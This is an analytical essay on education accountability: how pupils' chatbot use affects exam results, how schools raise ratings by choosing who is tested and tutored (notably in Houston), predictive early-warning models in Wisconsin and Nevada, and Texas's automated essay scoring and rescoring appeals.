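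Losses in the high-stakes entrance exams took longer to appear. Pupils who had used AI for at least two years scored 24 percent lower on the senior high school exam and 18 percent lower on the college exam. Across all users, the average loss was only about 7 percent on each. Many had started using AI recently, and the exams cover several years of work.

Among pupils who did not use AI, those with better homework marks also did better in exams. But among AI users with above-average homework marks, those with higher homework marks tended to have lower exam marks. A teacher who used homework to find the strongest pupils in that group would have picked many of those who had learned least.

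Before they started using AI, the users had almost the same marks as the other pupils, and the two groups' marks had changed in the same way over time, which strengthens the comparison. The loss was also 23 percent on county-wide exams, so it did not result from individual teachers changing their own tests. But pupils chose when to start using AI, and something else in their lives may have changed at the same time. The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* gives the example of parents leaving to work elsewhere, which can both lower a child's marks and lead the child to use AI.

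Strömberg and colleagues reply that a drop of more than 20 percent over six months was extremely rare without AI, happening to only five pupils in their sample. This reply works well for family troubles, which should also affect pupils who never use AI. It works less well for a change that usually comes with AI, such as getting a first smartphone, because few pupils with new phones would remain in the comparison group. A phone used only for games would not raise homework marks, so it could explain at most part of the pattern.

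It is harder to explain why the estimated loss after five months of use fell from about 25 percent in early 2023 to 16 percent by June 2025. The early figure includes pupils who said they had started in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT's release, when few chatbots could have done their homework well. Some pupils may have misremembered the date. The paper argues that reporting too early a date would only make the effect seem to start slowly, but the estimated loss had already reached about 25 percent within five months. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that pupils or teachers gradually adapted to AI, but something besides AI may have lowered the marks of the earliest users.

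The effect is also very large. The 20 percent fall in monthly exam marks equals 1.4 SD, enough to take a pupil from the middle of the group to about the eighth percentile. According to the World Bank article, this is more than four times the gain in the Nigerian tutoring trial. The figure is so high partly because averages across seven to nine subjects vary less between pupils than marks in one subject do, so the same fall amounts to more standard deviations. In mathematics alone the loss was 22 percent, or 0.84 SD, which would still take an average pupil to about the 20th percentile.

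Strömberg and colleagues note that their percentages are close to the 17 percent loss in Turkey. But the July version of the paper by Contractor and Reyes puts the Turkish loss at 0.19 standard deviations, and by that measure the Chinese loss in mathematics was more than four times as large. Some difference is reasonable, because the Turkish pupils took their exam in the same 90-minute session as their practice, while the Chinese pupils had used AI for months. Even so, the Chinese study is more convincing about the direction of the effect than about its size.

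### How AI could raise learning in one place and lower it in another

In an experiment by Contractor and Reyes, American undergraduates at one college who could use AI scored higher on later tests taken without it. Contractor and Reyes also combined 14 other experiments that gave learners AI and then tested them without it, and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations.

Time probably explains much of the conflict. A pupil who finishes early at home can stop working, but the undergraduates worked in a laboratory with little else to do, and both groups used about 33 of their 35 minutes. The students with AI spent less of that time writing and more reading and searching.

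AI could make each minute of study more productive and still reduce the total amount learned if students spend less time studying. Without AI, the undergraduates went from 31 percent of answers correct before the session to 56 percent after it, a rise of about 26 points. AI added another 7 points, so students who used it learned about 28 percent more in the same time. As a rough estimate, if learning is proportional to time, a student with that advantage who cuts study time by more than 22 percent will learn less overall. The high school students on ALEKS cut their time on word problems by 31 percent, and the Chinese pupils cut their homework time by about 30 percent, though nobody has shown that either group had the same advantage per minute.

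The Chinese results partly fit this explanation, because AI users who spent as much time on homework as other pupils scored about as well in exams. After more than five months of use, however, 81 percent of users were finishing their homework in under 50 minutes, faster than almost anyone without AI. The lost homework time was only 5 or 6 percent of the pupils' weekly study time, which seems too little to cause a 20 percent fall in exam marks. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that pupils also used AI to do other schoolwork, and that practising problems teaches more per hour than most other study.

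What students ask the AI to do also matters. In the experiment by Contractor and Reyes, some students mainly had AI write for them, and graders rated their essays 1.5 standard deviations above essays written without AI. A week later, the same students wrote without help and scored slightly below the comparison group. But only about six students were in this category, so chance could easily account for their later results. The share of AI users in the category fell from 32 percent in the paper's July version to 9 percent in the October revision, which added a mixed group.

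Experiments that steer students towards one kind of AI use give better evidence. Contractor and Reyes found six, using methods such as tutors that withhold answers, written guidance and compulsory note-taking. Steering raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 SD in four of them and made no clear difference in the other two.

The undergraduates also had a reason to learn the material, because they earned lottery tickets for correct test answers as well as for good essays. But homework that counts towards a grade mainly rewards the quality of the homework. Contractor and Reyes point out that before AI, even students who cared only about grades had to read and write to get them, and so learned something. With AI, they can get the grade without much reading or writing.

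The undergraduates' gain is uncertain. AI access also increased rule-breaking on the first test, and leaving out the students who admitted breaking the rules cuts the gain nearly in half, to 0.15 SD. No one broke the rules on the second test a week later, but the gain on that test was not quite statistically significant. The students attended a selective college, and one session cannot show what a year of unsupervised use would do.

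### Whether schools have reason to look away

If AI raises homework marks and lowers exam marks, its effect on pass rates depends on how a school combines them. Suppose both start at the same average, and then homework marks rise by 18 percent and exam marks fall by 20 percent, the changes seen in China. The average combined mark would rise only if homework counted for more than about 53 percent of it.

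| Weight of homework in the course grade | Change in the average grade |
|---|---|
| 20% | −12% |
| 50% | −1% |
| 80% | +10% |
| 100% | +18% |

Average grades rise only if homework counts for more than about 53 percent of the total mark. An online course with no supervised test is at the bottom of the table because a chatbot can help with all the assessed work. The pass rate would fall at a school that relies mostly on supervised exams, even if its pupils used AI in the same way.

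Strömberg and colleagues recommend giving more weight to closed-book tests, which would restore the link between effort and reward. But if a school cut the weight of homework from 80 percent to 20 percent, its average grade would fall from 10 percent above the old level to 12 percent below it before its pupils had time to change their habits. If the state rates schools on completed courses, that school could look worse than a neighbouring school that changed nothing.

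Individual teachers also have reasons to ignore a suspicion that a chatbot wrote a pupil's essay. Proving it takes time and may mean arguing with the pupil's parents. If the teacher succeeds, the pupil may fail, which lowers the school's figures.

A school rated on completions has a reason to ignore AI-written work. The Washington audit found that staff under pressure to graduate pupils broke the rules on attendance and credit recovery. It is reasonable to infer that some would also tolerate AI-written work, but the studies of AI and learning did not examine this. None compared how staff treated AI use in schools with more or less to gain from high pass rates.

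The Chinese county shows the risk of reading too much into schools' inaction. Its schools prepare pupils for closed-book entrance exams, so they gain little from inflated homework marks, yet the losses persisted. Strömberg and colleagues suggest some innocent reasons why schools did not act. By their estimate, AI had lowered the county's average exam mark by only 3.4 percent over the two school years to June 2024. Most teachers see a pupil's marks in only one subject, where a 20 percent fall is not especially unusual. Pupils may not connect a gradual decline with AI. In the Turkish experiment, pupils who did worse in the exam did not think they had learned less.

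A rise in pass rates can also reflect real learning. A pupil who was going to fail algebra might ask a chatbot to explain each step and then pass on merit. Schools can check this by comparing course grades with supervised results for the same pupils. If both rise, AI has probably helped, or at least done no harm. If only the grades rise, some of the new credits do not represent learning.

Indiana's new high school ratings could allow a comparison of grades with test results, because they may include both advanced courses and end-of-course tests. The state could look for a motive by checking whether the gap between the two grows fastest in schools just short of a better rating. Such a pattern would still not establish that staff knew what their pupils were doing. In Washington, establishing what staff knew took an audit of individual pupils' records and interviews with their teachers.

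## Choosing who is tested and who gets help

A school can raise its rating without improving lessons or inflating marks. A test's pass rate depends on who takes it as well as on what they know, so the rate goes up when weak pupils don't take the test. It also goes up when staff move their help from the weakest pupils to those just below the pass mark.

### Ten pupils and one cut score

Ten pupils at a hypothetical school would score 8, 12, 15, 19, 22, 23, 26, 29, 33 and 37 points on the Texas fourth-grade mathematics test. Four would reach the 24 points needed for "Meets Grade Level". The table shows what the school could do if an hour of tutoring raised any pupil's score by one point.

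| What the school does | Pupils tested | Share reaching 24 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | 10 | 40% | 22.4 |
| Keeps the three weakest pupils away | 7 | 57% | 27.0 |
| Moves three hours from the weakest pupil to the pupils at 22 and 23 | 10 | 60% | 22.4 |
| Gives the weakest pupil three extra hours | 10 | 40% | 22.7 |

Only the last option adds any learning overall, and it doesn't change the pass rate. Texas counts three cut scores, so a school there also has a reason to help the pupil who scored 15, three points short of "Approaches", and the pupil who scored 29, two points short of "Masters". It has little reason to help the pupil who scored 8.

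The federal 95 percent rule blocks the crudest way of leaving pupils out, which is simply not testing them. If a school tests seven of its ten pupils and four succeed, it has to divide the four by 9.5 (95 percent of ten) rather than by seven, which gives 42 percent instead of 57. But the rule doesn't help if the missing pupils have left the school or have not yet taken the course.

### Exemptions, suspensions and pupils who disappear

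Before No Child Left Behind, schools could often exclude pupils with disabilities from the test results used to judge the school. The economists David Figlio and Lawrence Getzler followed individual pupils in Florida before and after the state introduced high-stakes tests. Schools became more likely to classify poor and previously low-scoring pupils as disabled, especially in poor schools at risk of a failing grade. Some of those children may have had disabilities that nobody had noticed, but that would not explain why the change was concentrated in the schools with the most to gain.

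Julie Cullen and Randall Reback found something similar in Texas in the 1990s. The state required each of several racial and income groups in a school to reach a certain pass rate, so exempting one more pupil could help the school a lot in one group and not at all in another. Schools tended to exempt more pupils where it helped them more, but Cullen and Reback judged this strategic behaviour to be only moderate.

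Schools can also keep weak pupils out of a test by suspending them while it is held. In *Testing, Crime and Punishment* (2006), Figlio examined 41,803 incidents in Florida in which schools had suspended two pupils and both had earlier test scores on record. The lower-scoring pupil tended to get the longer suspension all year round, but the gap in suspension length widened around the test dates, and only in grades that took the tests. Weaker pupils may well play a worse part in such incidents, but that would not easily explain why the gap widened only at those times and in those grades.

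In El Paso, superintendent Lorenzo Garcia, who later went to prison, led a scheme to raise scores by "banishing low-scoring students", as the Texas Observer put it in a 2012 investigation. Tenth-grade results counted for the rating, so staff kept some pupils out of that grade by holding them back in ninth or moving them straight to eleventh.

In England, a secondary school's results cover the pupils on its roll in January of their exam year. Removing a pupil before then, without a formal exclusion and for the school's benefit, is called off-rolling. Ofsted reported in 2018 that about 19,000 pupils had left their school's roll between January of Year 10 and January of Year 11, the exam year, and that about half did not reappear at another state school. Some had emigrated, moved to private schools or begun home education by choice, so these departures are worth asking about but cannot all be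 counted as off-rolling.

### "Bubble kids"

The sociologist Jennifer Booher-Jennings described the other method in *Below the Bubble* (2005), a study of an urban elementary school in Texas. A consultant advised teachers to sort pupils into three colour groups by their practice-test results. Green was for those who would certainly pass. Red was for the "hopeless cases" and for pupils whose scores would not count because they had joined the school too late in the year. Teachers were to concentrate on the yellow group, the "bubble kids", who might pass with a little extra help.

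One school can't show how common the practice is. In *Left Behind by Design*, Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach (2010) looked for its effects across Chicago. They compared pupils who took a test after it began to carry serious consequences with pupils who had similar earlier scores but took it before. They did this for No Child Left Behind in 2002 and for a similar programme the city had introduced in 1996. Both times, scores rose noticeably among pupils in the middle of the range but not among the weakest. The standard pupils had to reach differed between grades and years, and the pattern of gains suggested that teachers shifted their attention towards pupils near it.

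Judging schools by pass rates can lead them to concentrate on pupils near the cut score, but it doesn't always. Helen Ladd and Douglas Lauen (2010) used ten years of records from North Carolina and found little or no evidence that failing schools neglected pupils far below the cut score. The state had been rewarding schools for pupils' growth since the 1990s, which may have given teachers a reason to keep helping everyone.

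### Biology and algebra in Houston

The most disputed recent case is in Houston, where Mike Miles has run the school district since the state takeover of 2023. His New Education System (NES) combines a central curriculum, closely supervised teaching and higher pay. It was used at 85 schools in the first year and about 130 in the second. Miles told Houston Landing in 2024 that the state test was "just a proxy for whether a kid can read". Since then, much of the argument over the district's gains has been about which pupils took which test.

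Texas pupils take the biology test in the year they take the course. Close to 90 percent normally do so in ninth grade, according to the Network for Public Education, an advocacy group that opposes Miles's claims. The Houston Chronicle found that NES high schools had delayed biology until tenth grade for all pupils except those in an advanced class. Thousands of others took a basic science course with no state test. This account of the Chronicle's findings comes from *The ‘Houston Miracle’ Shell Game*, an August 2026 opinion essay in the Texas Observer by critics of the takeover.

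KPRC 2's *Mike Miles* (2024), a local television report, shows that the share of pupils at grade level in biology rose by 14 points in 2024, and by 18 points at NES schools. In the other four high school subjects, the share rose by five points at most. These results fit well with weaker pupils being left out of biology testing, which could easily produce a jump of that size. If 40 of 100 pupils would reach grade level, and the school holds back 25 pupils of whom only two or three would have done so, the rate rises to about 50 percent.

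But a one-year delay can inflate the results only once. In 2025 the pupils who had waited should have taken the test as tenth-graders, alongside that year's advanced ninth-graders, returning the mix of pupils roughly to normal. Yet the biology rate rose from 54 percent in 2024 to 63 in 2025 and 73 in 2026, according to figures from KPRC 2 (2026). If selection had been the whole explanation, the rate would have dropped back towards 40 percent.

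Part of the later rise may come from selection, because the NES grew from 11 high schools in its first year to 16 by 2025–26, and each new school could start delaying pupils. The delayed pupils were also a year older when they took the test, and biology results across the Houston area improved by six points in 2025. Still, selection explains the first year's gain much better than it does the next two.

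The dispute over algebra concerns strong pupils, who often take Algebra I in eighth grade, a year early, and take the Algebra I test instead of the ordinary eighth-grade one. The Texas Observer essay cites a 2025 Texas Monthly investigation, which found that Miles had cut eighth-grade Algebra I enrolment by more than half at ten NES middle schools, including five that dropped the course. Hundreds of strong pupils then took the ordinary test and raised its results. Reform Austin's *The STAAR Strategy*, which also summarises the investigation, reports the district's explanation that the changes to algebra and biology gave English-language learners and under-resourced schools more time to build foundations. When city council members questioned the ratings, Miles replied that algebra enrolment had been consistent and that tenth grade was a fine time to take biology, according to the Houston Defender.

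Some independent figures support Miles. *STAAR scores matter to economic opportunity. Here’s what this year’s show* (2025), an analysis by the local education nonprofit Good Reason Houston, found that fewer Houston pupils took the Algebra I test in both 2024 and 2025. But total enrolment had fallen faster since 2019, and a larger share of eighth-graders took Algebra I in 2025 than in 2019. This is good evidence against a collapse across the district, but weak evidence about the ten schools, because the analysis gives no figures for individual schools and compares 2025 with 2019, not with the last year before the takeover.

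### More pupils in advanced mathematics

Houston then moved the other way. By 2026 more than 3,000 eighth-graders were taking Algebra I, an increase of roughly 1,400, according to KPRC 2's *HISD STAAR scores show academic gains three years after state takeover*. A 2023 state law probably contributed. It automatically places pupils with strong elementary results in advanced mathematics (KSAT, 2026).

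This is good for the pupils if they can keep up, but it also changes who takes each test. In 2026, 42 percent of Houston's seventh-graders took the eighth-grade test or Algebra I, according to the Houston Defender, and results on the seventh-grade test fell. The district and the state pointed out that the strongest pupils were no longer taking that test. When the district counted all its seventh-graders, whichever test they took, the share at grade level had risen by 13 percentage points since 2023.

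The same movement can make other results look better than they are. Houston's eighth-grade mathematics results rose by 19 points over the same period, but the pupils taking that test now include many able seventh-graders. The departure of able eighth-graders for Algebra I has the opposite effect. Algebra I results also rise temporarily when a district starts more pupils early, because its strong eighth-graders take the test in the same year as strong ninth-graders who had no chance to take it early. As an invented example, if 12,000 other pupils took Algebra I and 55 percent reached grade level, adding 1,400 eighth-graders of whom 85 percent did would raise the rate to 58 percent. This suggests that early starters account for a small part of the district's 24-point rise since 2023.

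At NES schools, the rise in Algebra I was much larger, from 20 to 63 percent, according to Houston ISD's *NES Students Saw Largest STAAR Gains in 2026*. Only an extreme change in the mix of pupils could produce that rise without better teaching or more effective test preparation.

### Credit for online modules

In autumn 2025, three weeks into the school year, Houston moved nearly 2,000 eleventh-graders from Algebra II to a course called Algebraic Reasoning. According to the Texas Observer essay, which relies on district records and state data, this was about half of all eleventh-graders at the 16 NES high schools and as many as 70 percent at some of them. At several schools in richer areas, fewer than 5 percent of eleventh-graders were in the course.

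Algebraic Reasoning used Texas College Bridge, which is mainly for seniors. A pupil who completed its online modules earned readiness credit for the school's rating, even after failing the college-readiness exam at the end. If 50 of a school's 100 graduates earned this credit in other ways, and 30 of the rest completed the modules, the school's readiness figure would rise from 50 to 80 even if none of the 30 passed the exam.

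According to the essay, the district moved every junior at these schools who was not certain to earn the credit some other way. One girl, who had been in advanced mathematics since ninth grade, got back into Algebra II only after a state senator offered to intervene. If the essay describes the rule accurately, the rule is the strongest evidence of goal displacement in the Houston case. It sorted pupils by whether they would earn credit for the school, so a pupil who was ready for Algebra II could still lose their place in it.

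The evidence that the course harmed pupils is weaker. The essay cites a study by Good Reason Houston in which pupils who took such courses became less likely to complete a degree. But schools usually give these courses to pupils who are already struggling, so a simple comparison would make the courses look worse than they are. Rice University's Kinder Institute concluded in 2025 that the courses were not strong predictors of college success, which is a good reason not to count them as proof of readiness, and the state has decided to stop doing so.

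These placements also cannot explain Houston's 2026 ratings, in which 205 schools earned an A or B, up from 93 in 2023. The readiness figure covers graduates, and the juniors of 2025–26 will not graduate until 2027, so moving them could help only future ratings. Seniors in earlier years, however, may have earned credit through the same program.

None of these accounts attributes the placements in biology, algebra or Texas College Bridge to AI, and school staff needed only a timetable and a list of pupils to make them.

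### Results that course changes could not affect

English I offers a cleaner comparison than biology because every Texas ninth-grader has to take it. The Network for Public Education, which accuses Miles of manipulating the biology results, accepts that nobody could have done the same in English I. The share of Houston pupils at grade level in English I rose from 41 percent in 2023 to 51 percent in 2026. This 10-point gain is far smaller than the 33-point rise in biology, but it is substantial, and delaying a course cannot explain it. It could include score inflation, since the ratings depend on the same state testing system.

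NAEP is a better check because it samples pupils by grade, so moving them between courses does not change who takes it. The average scores below are from Houston ISD's *NAEP 2024 Mathematics and Reading TUDA Results* (2025).

| NAEP test | Houston 2022 | Houston 2024 | Change in Houston | Change in Texas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth-grade mathematics | 226 | 233 | +7 | +2 |
| Fourth-grade reading | 203 | 206 | +3 | −2 |
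| Eighth-grade mathematics | 265 | 264 | −1 | −4 |
| Eighth-grade reading | 247 | 247 | 0 | −3 |

Houston Landing reported that only the gain in fourth-grade mathematics was statistically significant. Pupils took the tests in early 2024, after about half a year under Miles and a year and a half under the previous superintendent, so neither deserves much of the credit or blame. Only 30 of the 108 Houston schools in the sample belonged to the NES. The results therefore can't confirm or refute the gains of the following two years. Pupils took NAEP again in 2026, and the Texas Education Agency's *National Assessment of Educational Progress* page lists the results as expected in winter 2027. Those results will be the first good outside check on Houston's elementary and middle schools under Miles, but won't cover high school biology or algebra.

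### What a forecast adds

A teacher can guess which pupils are close to passing, but a predictive model is more accurate and can cover every pupil in a district. Suppose a model predicts pupils' scores on the Texas mathematics test, and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of four points. Suppose also that the school has one block of tutoring to give, which would raise any pupil's score by three points.

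| Forecast score | Chance of reaching 24 without tutoring | Chance with tutoring | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.1% | 1.2% | 1.1 |
| 22.5 | 35.4% | 64.6% | 29.2 |
| 33 | 98.8% | 99.9% | 1.1 |

Each pupil would learn the same amount from the tutoring. A school that wants to help the neediest should sort its list by forecast score and start with the pupil at 12, while one that wants the highest pass rate should sort by the last column and start with the pupil at 22.5. Both schools would use the same model and data, so an outsider could not tell from the software which goal a school was pursuing.

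Better forecasts make the second strategy more effective. If the typical error falls from four points to two, tutoring the pupil at 22.5 raises the chance of passing by 55 percentage points instead of 29, because the school wastes less help on pupils who would pass or fail regardless. A more accurate model can therefore do the weakest pupils more harm if the school uses it to raise the pass rate, but more good if the school uses it to identify them.

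Schools already have forecasts of pupils' state test results. The publisher of the MAP test, for example, provides tables that link a pupil's MAP score to a likely state result. However, there is little documented evidence of schools using AI specifically to pick out pupils near a cut score, and the best-studied systems were built to find pupils in trouble.

### Wisconsin's warning system

Wisconsin ran one of these, the Dropout Early Warning System, from 2012 to 2023. It used more than 40 facts about each middle school pupil, including test scores, absences, family income and race, to predict whether the pupil would graduate from high school on time. Route Fifty's *Takeaways from our investigation into Wisconsin’s racially inequitable dropout algorithm* (2023) describes the lists schools received, which marked each pupil green for low risk, yellow for moderate or red for high. The Texas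 school Booher-Jennings studied used the same colours, but Wisconsin advised staff to begin with the red group.

*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the system on about 215,000 pupils. The system ranked them fairly well. Nearly 97 percent of the green group graduated on time, as did 83 percent of the yellow group and just under 70 percent of the red group. Most pupils labelled red still graduated on time, although some may have done so because the label brought them help.

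To find out whether a red label helped pupils graduate on time, the researchers compared pupils just on either side of the line between yellow and red. These pupils had almost the same predicted risk, so any sudden difference in their graduation rates should come from the label. They estimated that a red label raised the chance of graduating on time by about 5 percentage points, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 12, so the label may have helped a good deal or not at all.

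It is also unclear what help the pupils got. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state gave schools no firm instructions on how to act on the scores and kept no systematic record of what the schools did. The effect may therefore have been small and uncertain because of the help rather than the forecasts.

The system also ranked some pupils unfairly. Among pupils whose actual chance of graduating on time was 80 percent, it gave white pupils a score of about 0.35 and others about 0.6. A lower score meant higher predicted risk, so a school that helped the lowest-scoring pupils first would have reached these white pupils before others who needed help equally. Perdomo and colleagues could not tell whether this had widened the gap in graduation rates.

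The researchers' most useful finding is that Wisconsin may not have needed to forecast which individual pupils would drop out. Once a model knew about a pupil's school and district, adding the pupil's own test scores and absences only slightly improved its predictions. Five schools accounted for a tenth of the state's dropouts. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that predictions based on whole schools or districts would be equally reliable and would offer "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes". They would also make it harder for a school to pick out the pupils whose improvement would most raise its rating. But Wisconsin is highly segregated, and the researchers warn against assuming the same result in places such as New York City.

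### Nevada's count of pupils at risk

Nevada used a predictive model to decide how much money schools would get. The state gives extra funding for pupils at risk of failing, and it used to count every pupil from a low-income family as at risk. It then switched to a score from Infinite Campus, a school record-keeping software company. The company's model uses grades, attendance and many other factors to predict whether a pupil will graduate. The New York Times reported in 2024 that the number of pupils counted as at risk had fallen from more than 270,000 to fewer than 65,000.

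Most of the missing 200,000 were still poor. The state had changed its definition of need from poverty to a high predicted chance of not graduating, and the software applied the new definition. One argument for the change is that not every poor child is struggling at school, and dividing the money among fewer pupils gives each of them more. But a school that helps a poor pupil attend regularly and earn good grades may lose the funding that paid for the help. Funding based on family income avoids this problem because schools can do very little to change what families earn.

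### Growth measures that count every pupil

A growth measure can count progress that a pass rate ignores. In the simplest kind, the state predicts each pupil's score from earlier results, subtracts the prediction from the actual score and averages the differences. In the ten-pupil school, three extra points raise the average by 0.3 whether the pupil at 8, 23 or 37 gains them.

Schools will still focus on the pupils whose scores rise most per hour of teaching, who may not be the weakest. But they no longer have a reason to neglect a child because the cut score is out of reach. Ladd and Lauen's study of North Carolina gives some support for this. Pressure to raise pass rates lowered stronger pupils' reading scores, by more in total than weaker pupils gained. Pressure to raise growth did not lower stronger pupils' reading scores.

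Texas's growth measure gives credit mainly when pupils move up from one performance band to another or stay in a high one, so it still has cutoffs, though more of them. It can also change a rating quickly. Houston Landing reported that Forest Brook Middle School in Houston went from an F to a B in one year in unofficial ratings, largely through growth. Growth on the official test can be inflated, like any other gain on that test.

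Judging schools by an average can tempt them to remove low-scoring pupils, because one very bad result can pull down the whole school's score. England's Progress 8 is an average measured in grades, with zero for typical progress. If 99 pupils average zero and one who has stopped attending scores −6, the school's score is −0.06. Removing that pupil from the roll, known as off-rolling, restores it to zero. Since 2018 the Department for Education has limited how negative a single pupil's score can be, which reduces the incentive to off-roll pupils but doesn't eliminate it.

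Growth measures would also have missed the delay in Houston's biology classes, because pupils take the state biology test only once and have no earlier biology score for comparison. A state could instead follow everyone who enters ninth grade together and report how many reach grade level in biology by the end of tenth grade, counting those who have not taken the test by then as not having reached it. A school could still delay the course for a pupil who needed more time, but its figures would improve only if more of that group eventually learned the biology.

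## When software marks the test

Supervised tests can keep chatbots out of the exam room, but software may still mark the answers. In Texas, it gives the final mark for most written answers on the STAAR tests, so school ratings depend partly on how closely its marks match those a human would give. Pupils who know what earns high marks from the software could also write for it instead of for a human reader.

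### How Texas builds and runs its engine

Scoring engines mark essays by measuring their features instead of reading them as people do. Palermo's *A Gentle Introduction to Automated Scoring*, which comes from a company that sells a scoring engine, explains that the software measures hundreds of features of each answer, such as the number of grammatical errors. It then finds the combination that best predicts the marks human experts gave, and applies that combination to new answers.

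Texas trains its engine separately for each question. Training starts with about 3,000 answers that humans have marked in two rounds, according to The Texas Tribune (2024). After pupils take the real test, engineers retrain the engine on between about 2,500 and 23,000 of the new answers to each question, according to *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, the Texas Education Agency's technical report on that year's reading and English tests. The engine then marks everything again, which keeps its marks in line with how pupils wrote, and how humans marked, that spring.

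Each test has two short written answers and one essay. Two people mark the essay, each giving up to three points for ideas and up to two for grammar, spelling and punctuation. The state adds their marks together, for a maximum of 10. The engine imitates this by combining the predictions of two models.

The engine marks every answer written in English, and about a quarter then go to humans, whose marks replace the engine's. The state picks only about a tenth of the answers at random, so this is not a quality check on a full quarter of the engine's work. The software flags the rest, either for unusual features such as unfamiliar vocabulary or for low confidence, which means that a separate statistical model predicts the engine's mark is unlikely to match a human's. In spring 2024, the engine gave the final mark for 71.8 percent of the 9.7 million answers, and humans gave it for 28.2 percent.

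Some answers get an automatic zero, including essays of eight words or fewer and those copied mostly from the question or the reading passage. These rules gave zeros to about 10 percent of all essays and nearly 16 percent of third-grade essays. The state applies the rules before it draws the random sample, so no human sees these essays unless someone asks for a review.

### What agreement with human markers shows

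On short answers in the random sample, the engine's mark matched the human mark 87.1 percent of the time on average, while two humans matched each other 84.8 percent of the time. The comparison slightly favours the engine because an expert settled the mark it had to match when two humans disagreed, and because the sample included some of the answers used to retrain it. Cambium Assessment, which built the engine, also evaluated it. Even so, the engine seems about as consistent with human markers on these questions as they are with each other.

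Essays are harder for both people and software to mark. On the tenth-grade essay, two humans gave the same mark for ideas only 59.6 percent of the time. When the state added the two marks together, on a scale from 0 to 6, the engine matched the human total for 49.8 percent of essays, differed by one point for 38 percent and differed by more for 12.2 percent.

Testing companies usually summarise such results with a statistic called quadratic weighted kappa:

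1 − (average squared gap between the two sets of marks) / (average squared gap if one set were shuffled at random)

For tenth-grade ideas, the reported spread of marks implies an average squared gap of about 1.1, compared with about 8.5 after shuffling. Kappa is therefore 1 − 1.1/8.5, or 0.87. Because the gaps are squared, a two-point miss counts four times as much as a one-point miss, so an engine that is often slightly wrong still gets a high kappa if its large misses are rare.

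Older engines have marked some groups of pupils differently from the way human markers did, but the Texas report found little sign of this. For each group it examined, including black, Latino and poor pupils and those still learning English, the engine's average marks were within 0.05 standard deviations of the human markers' averages.

All these figures describe essays by pupils who were mostly trying to answer the question. Suppose an engine gives higher marks to longer essays because good writers usually write more, and 200 pupils out of 10,000 memorise a long, fluent essay unrelated to the question. If the engine gives them all high marks, its overall agreement with human markers falls by at most two percentage points, which is less than the normal variation between questions. An engine can therefore mark nearly all pupils accurately while giving the wrong mark to every pupil coached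 to exploit it.

Retraining on each year's answers offers some protection. If human markers give padded essays low marks, the next version of the engine should give less weight to length. But it can learn this only if the sample contains enough padded essays and the human markers recognise the padding.

### What the Texas appeals can and cannot show

A family or school district can ask for a human to re-mark an answer. *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026) reports that the state received 2,758 requests on reading tests in spring 2024, 21,620 in spring 2025 and 64,489 in spring 2026. The state raised more than 13,300 reading scores after the 2026 reviews. Computers had given the original marks in 58 percent of those cases and humans in the rest.

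The growth in requests does not mean marking got worse. Allison Matney of the Texas Center for School Accountability told Menchaca that superintendents had heard about the process from each other and from the news. The success rate also fell, from at least 28 percent in 2025 to about 21 percent in 2026, as expected if districts had started with their most promising cases.

The 58 percent figure represents about 7,700 engine marks, compared with about 5,600 human ones. These counts don't show whether the engine had a higher error rate, because we don't know how many marks of each kind the schools challenged. The table shows three invented possibilities, all consistent with the reported totals.

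| Engine marks challenged | Human marks challenged | Share of engine marks raised | Share of human marks raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 14,489 | 15% | 39% |
| 37,400 | 27,089 | 21% | 21% |
| 30,000 | 34,489 | 26% | 16% |

If the engine gave 72 percent of final marks in 2026, as it did in 2024, and schools challenged engine and human marks equally often, an engine as accurate as the human markers would account for about 72 percent of the raised scores. Its actual share was lower, but it would be unfair to conclude that the humans were less accurate, because Texas sends them the borderline answers that are hardest to mark.

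Marks cannot go down on review, according to the Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025), so even the right totals would not show whether the engine is faulty. Two human markers disagreed on the score for ideas on roughly 40 percent of tenth-grade essays. If the second marker is equally likely to be stricter or kinder, about 20 percent of essays will get a higher mark from a second reading, whether a person or the engine marked them first. Schools also choose which answers to challenge, and naturally pick those whose marks seem too low. A success rate of 21 percent is therefore not evidence that the engine is faulty.

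The third-grade results from 2025 are more worrying. Statewide, about 70 percent of the third-grade tests that schools submitted received higher scores. In Dallas, 85 percent did, and nearly 40 percent of the district's submissions gained four points or more on the 10-point essay scale. Ordinary disagreement between markers is unlikely to produce changes that large so often. The automatic zeros, which were most common in third grade in 2024, are a possible cause, but the figures do not show whether the essays that received zeros were the ones that gained.

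A fairer test of the engine would have experts re-mark two random samples of answers, one marked by the engine and one by humans, without telling them which was which. The experts should be able to lower marks as well as raise them.

### Corrections to the ratings

In August 2025 the state published ratings for Arlington's schools without the results of the district's rescoring requests, although the district had submitted 4,370 requests on time, according to Arlington ISD (2025). The state corrected the ratings in December after an appeal. Arlington ISD (2025) reported that 38 schools rose in their overall score or in one of its parts, and that six improved by a letter grade. Berry Elementary went from an F to a D, a serious correction because a district can lose its elected board after five Fs in a row. Two separate problems contributed to the error: some answers were first marked too low,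 and the state left the corrected marks out of its calculation.

A larger correction in September 2026 came from an annual review, in which experts re-marked reading-test questions that pupils answer by typing a number, word or phrase. Menchaca (2026), in *11 Texas districts, campuses to see A-F ratings increase*, reports that about 27,200 pupils gained credit, or 1.7 percent of the exams reviewed. Nine schools and five districts got a better letter grade. The state said that its engine had marked none of these answers, so the corrections do not count as engine mistakes.

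### The state's defence

The state's case for the engine is mainly about cost and speed. Since 2023, Texas law has limited multiple-choice questions to 75 percent of the points on a test, so pupils now write far more. *Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District* (2025), from the Fifteenth Court of Appeals, puts the number of written answers in 2024 at about 15.8 million, with results due within 21 days of the test. The agency estimates that marking them all by hand would take four to five times as many people and cost another $15 million to $20 million a year. That is about a dollar an answer, which seems affordable for a test that can decide who runs a school district. Finding and training enough good markers for a few weeks' work may be the harder problem.

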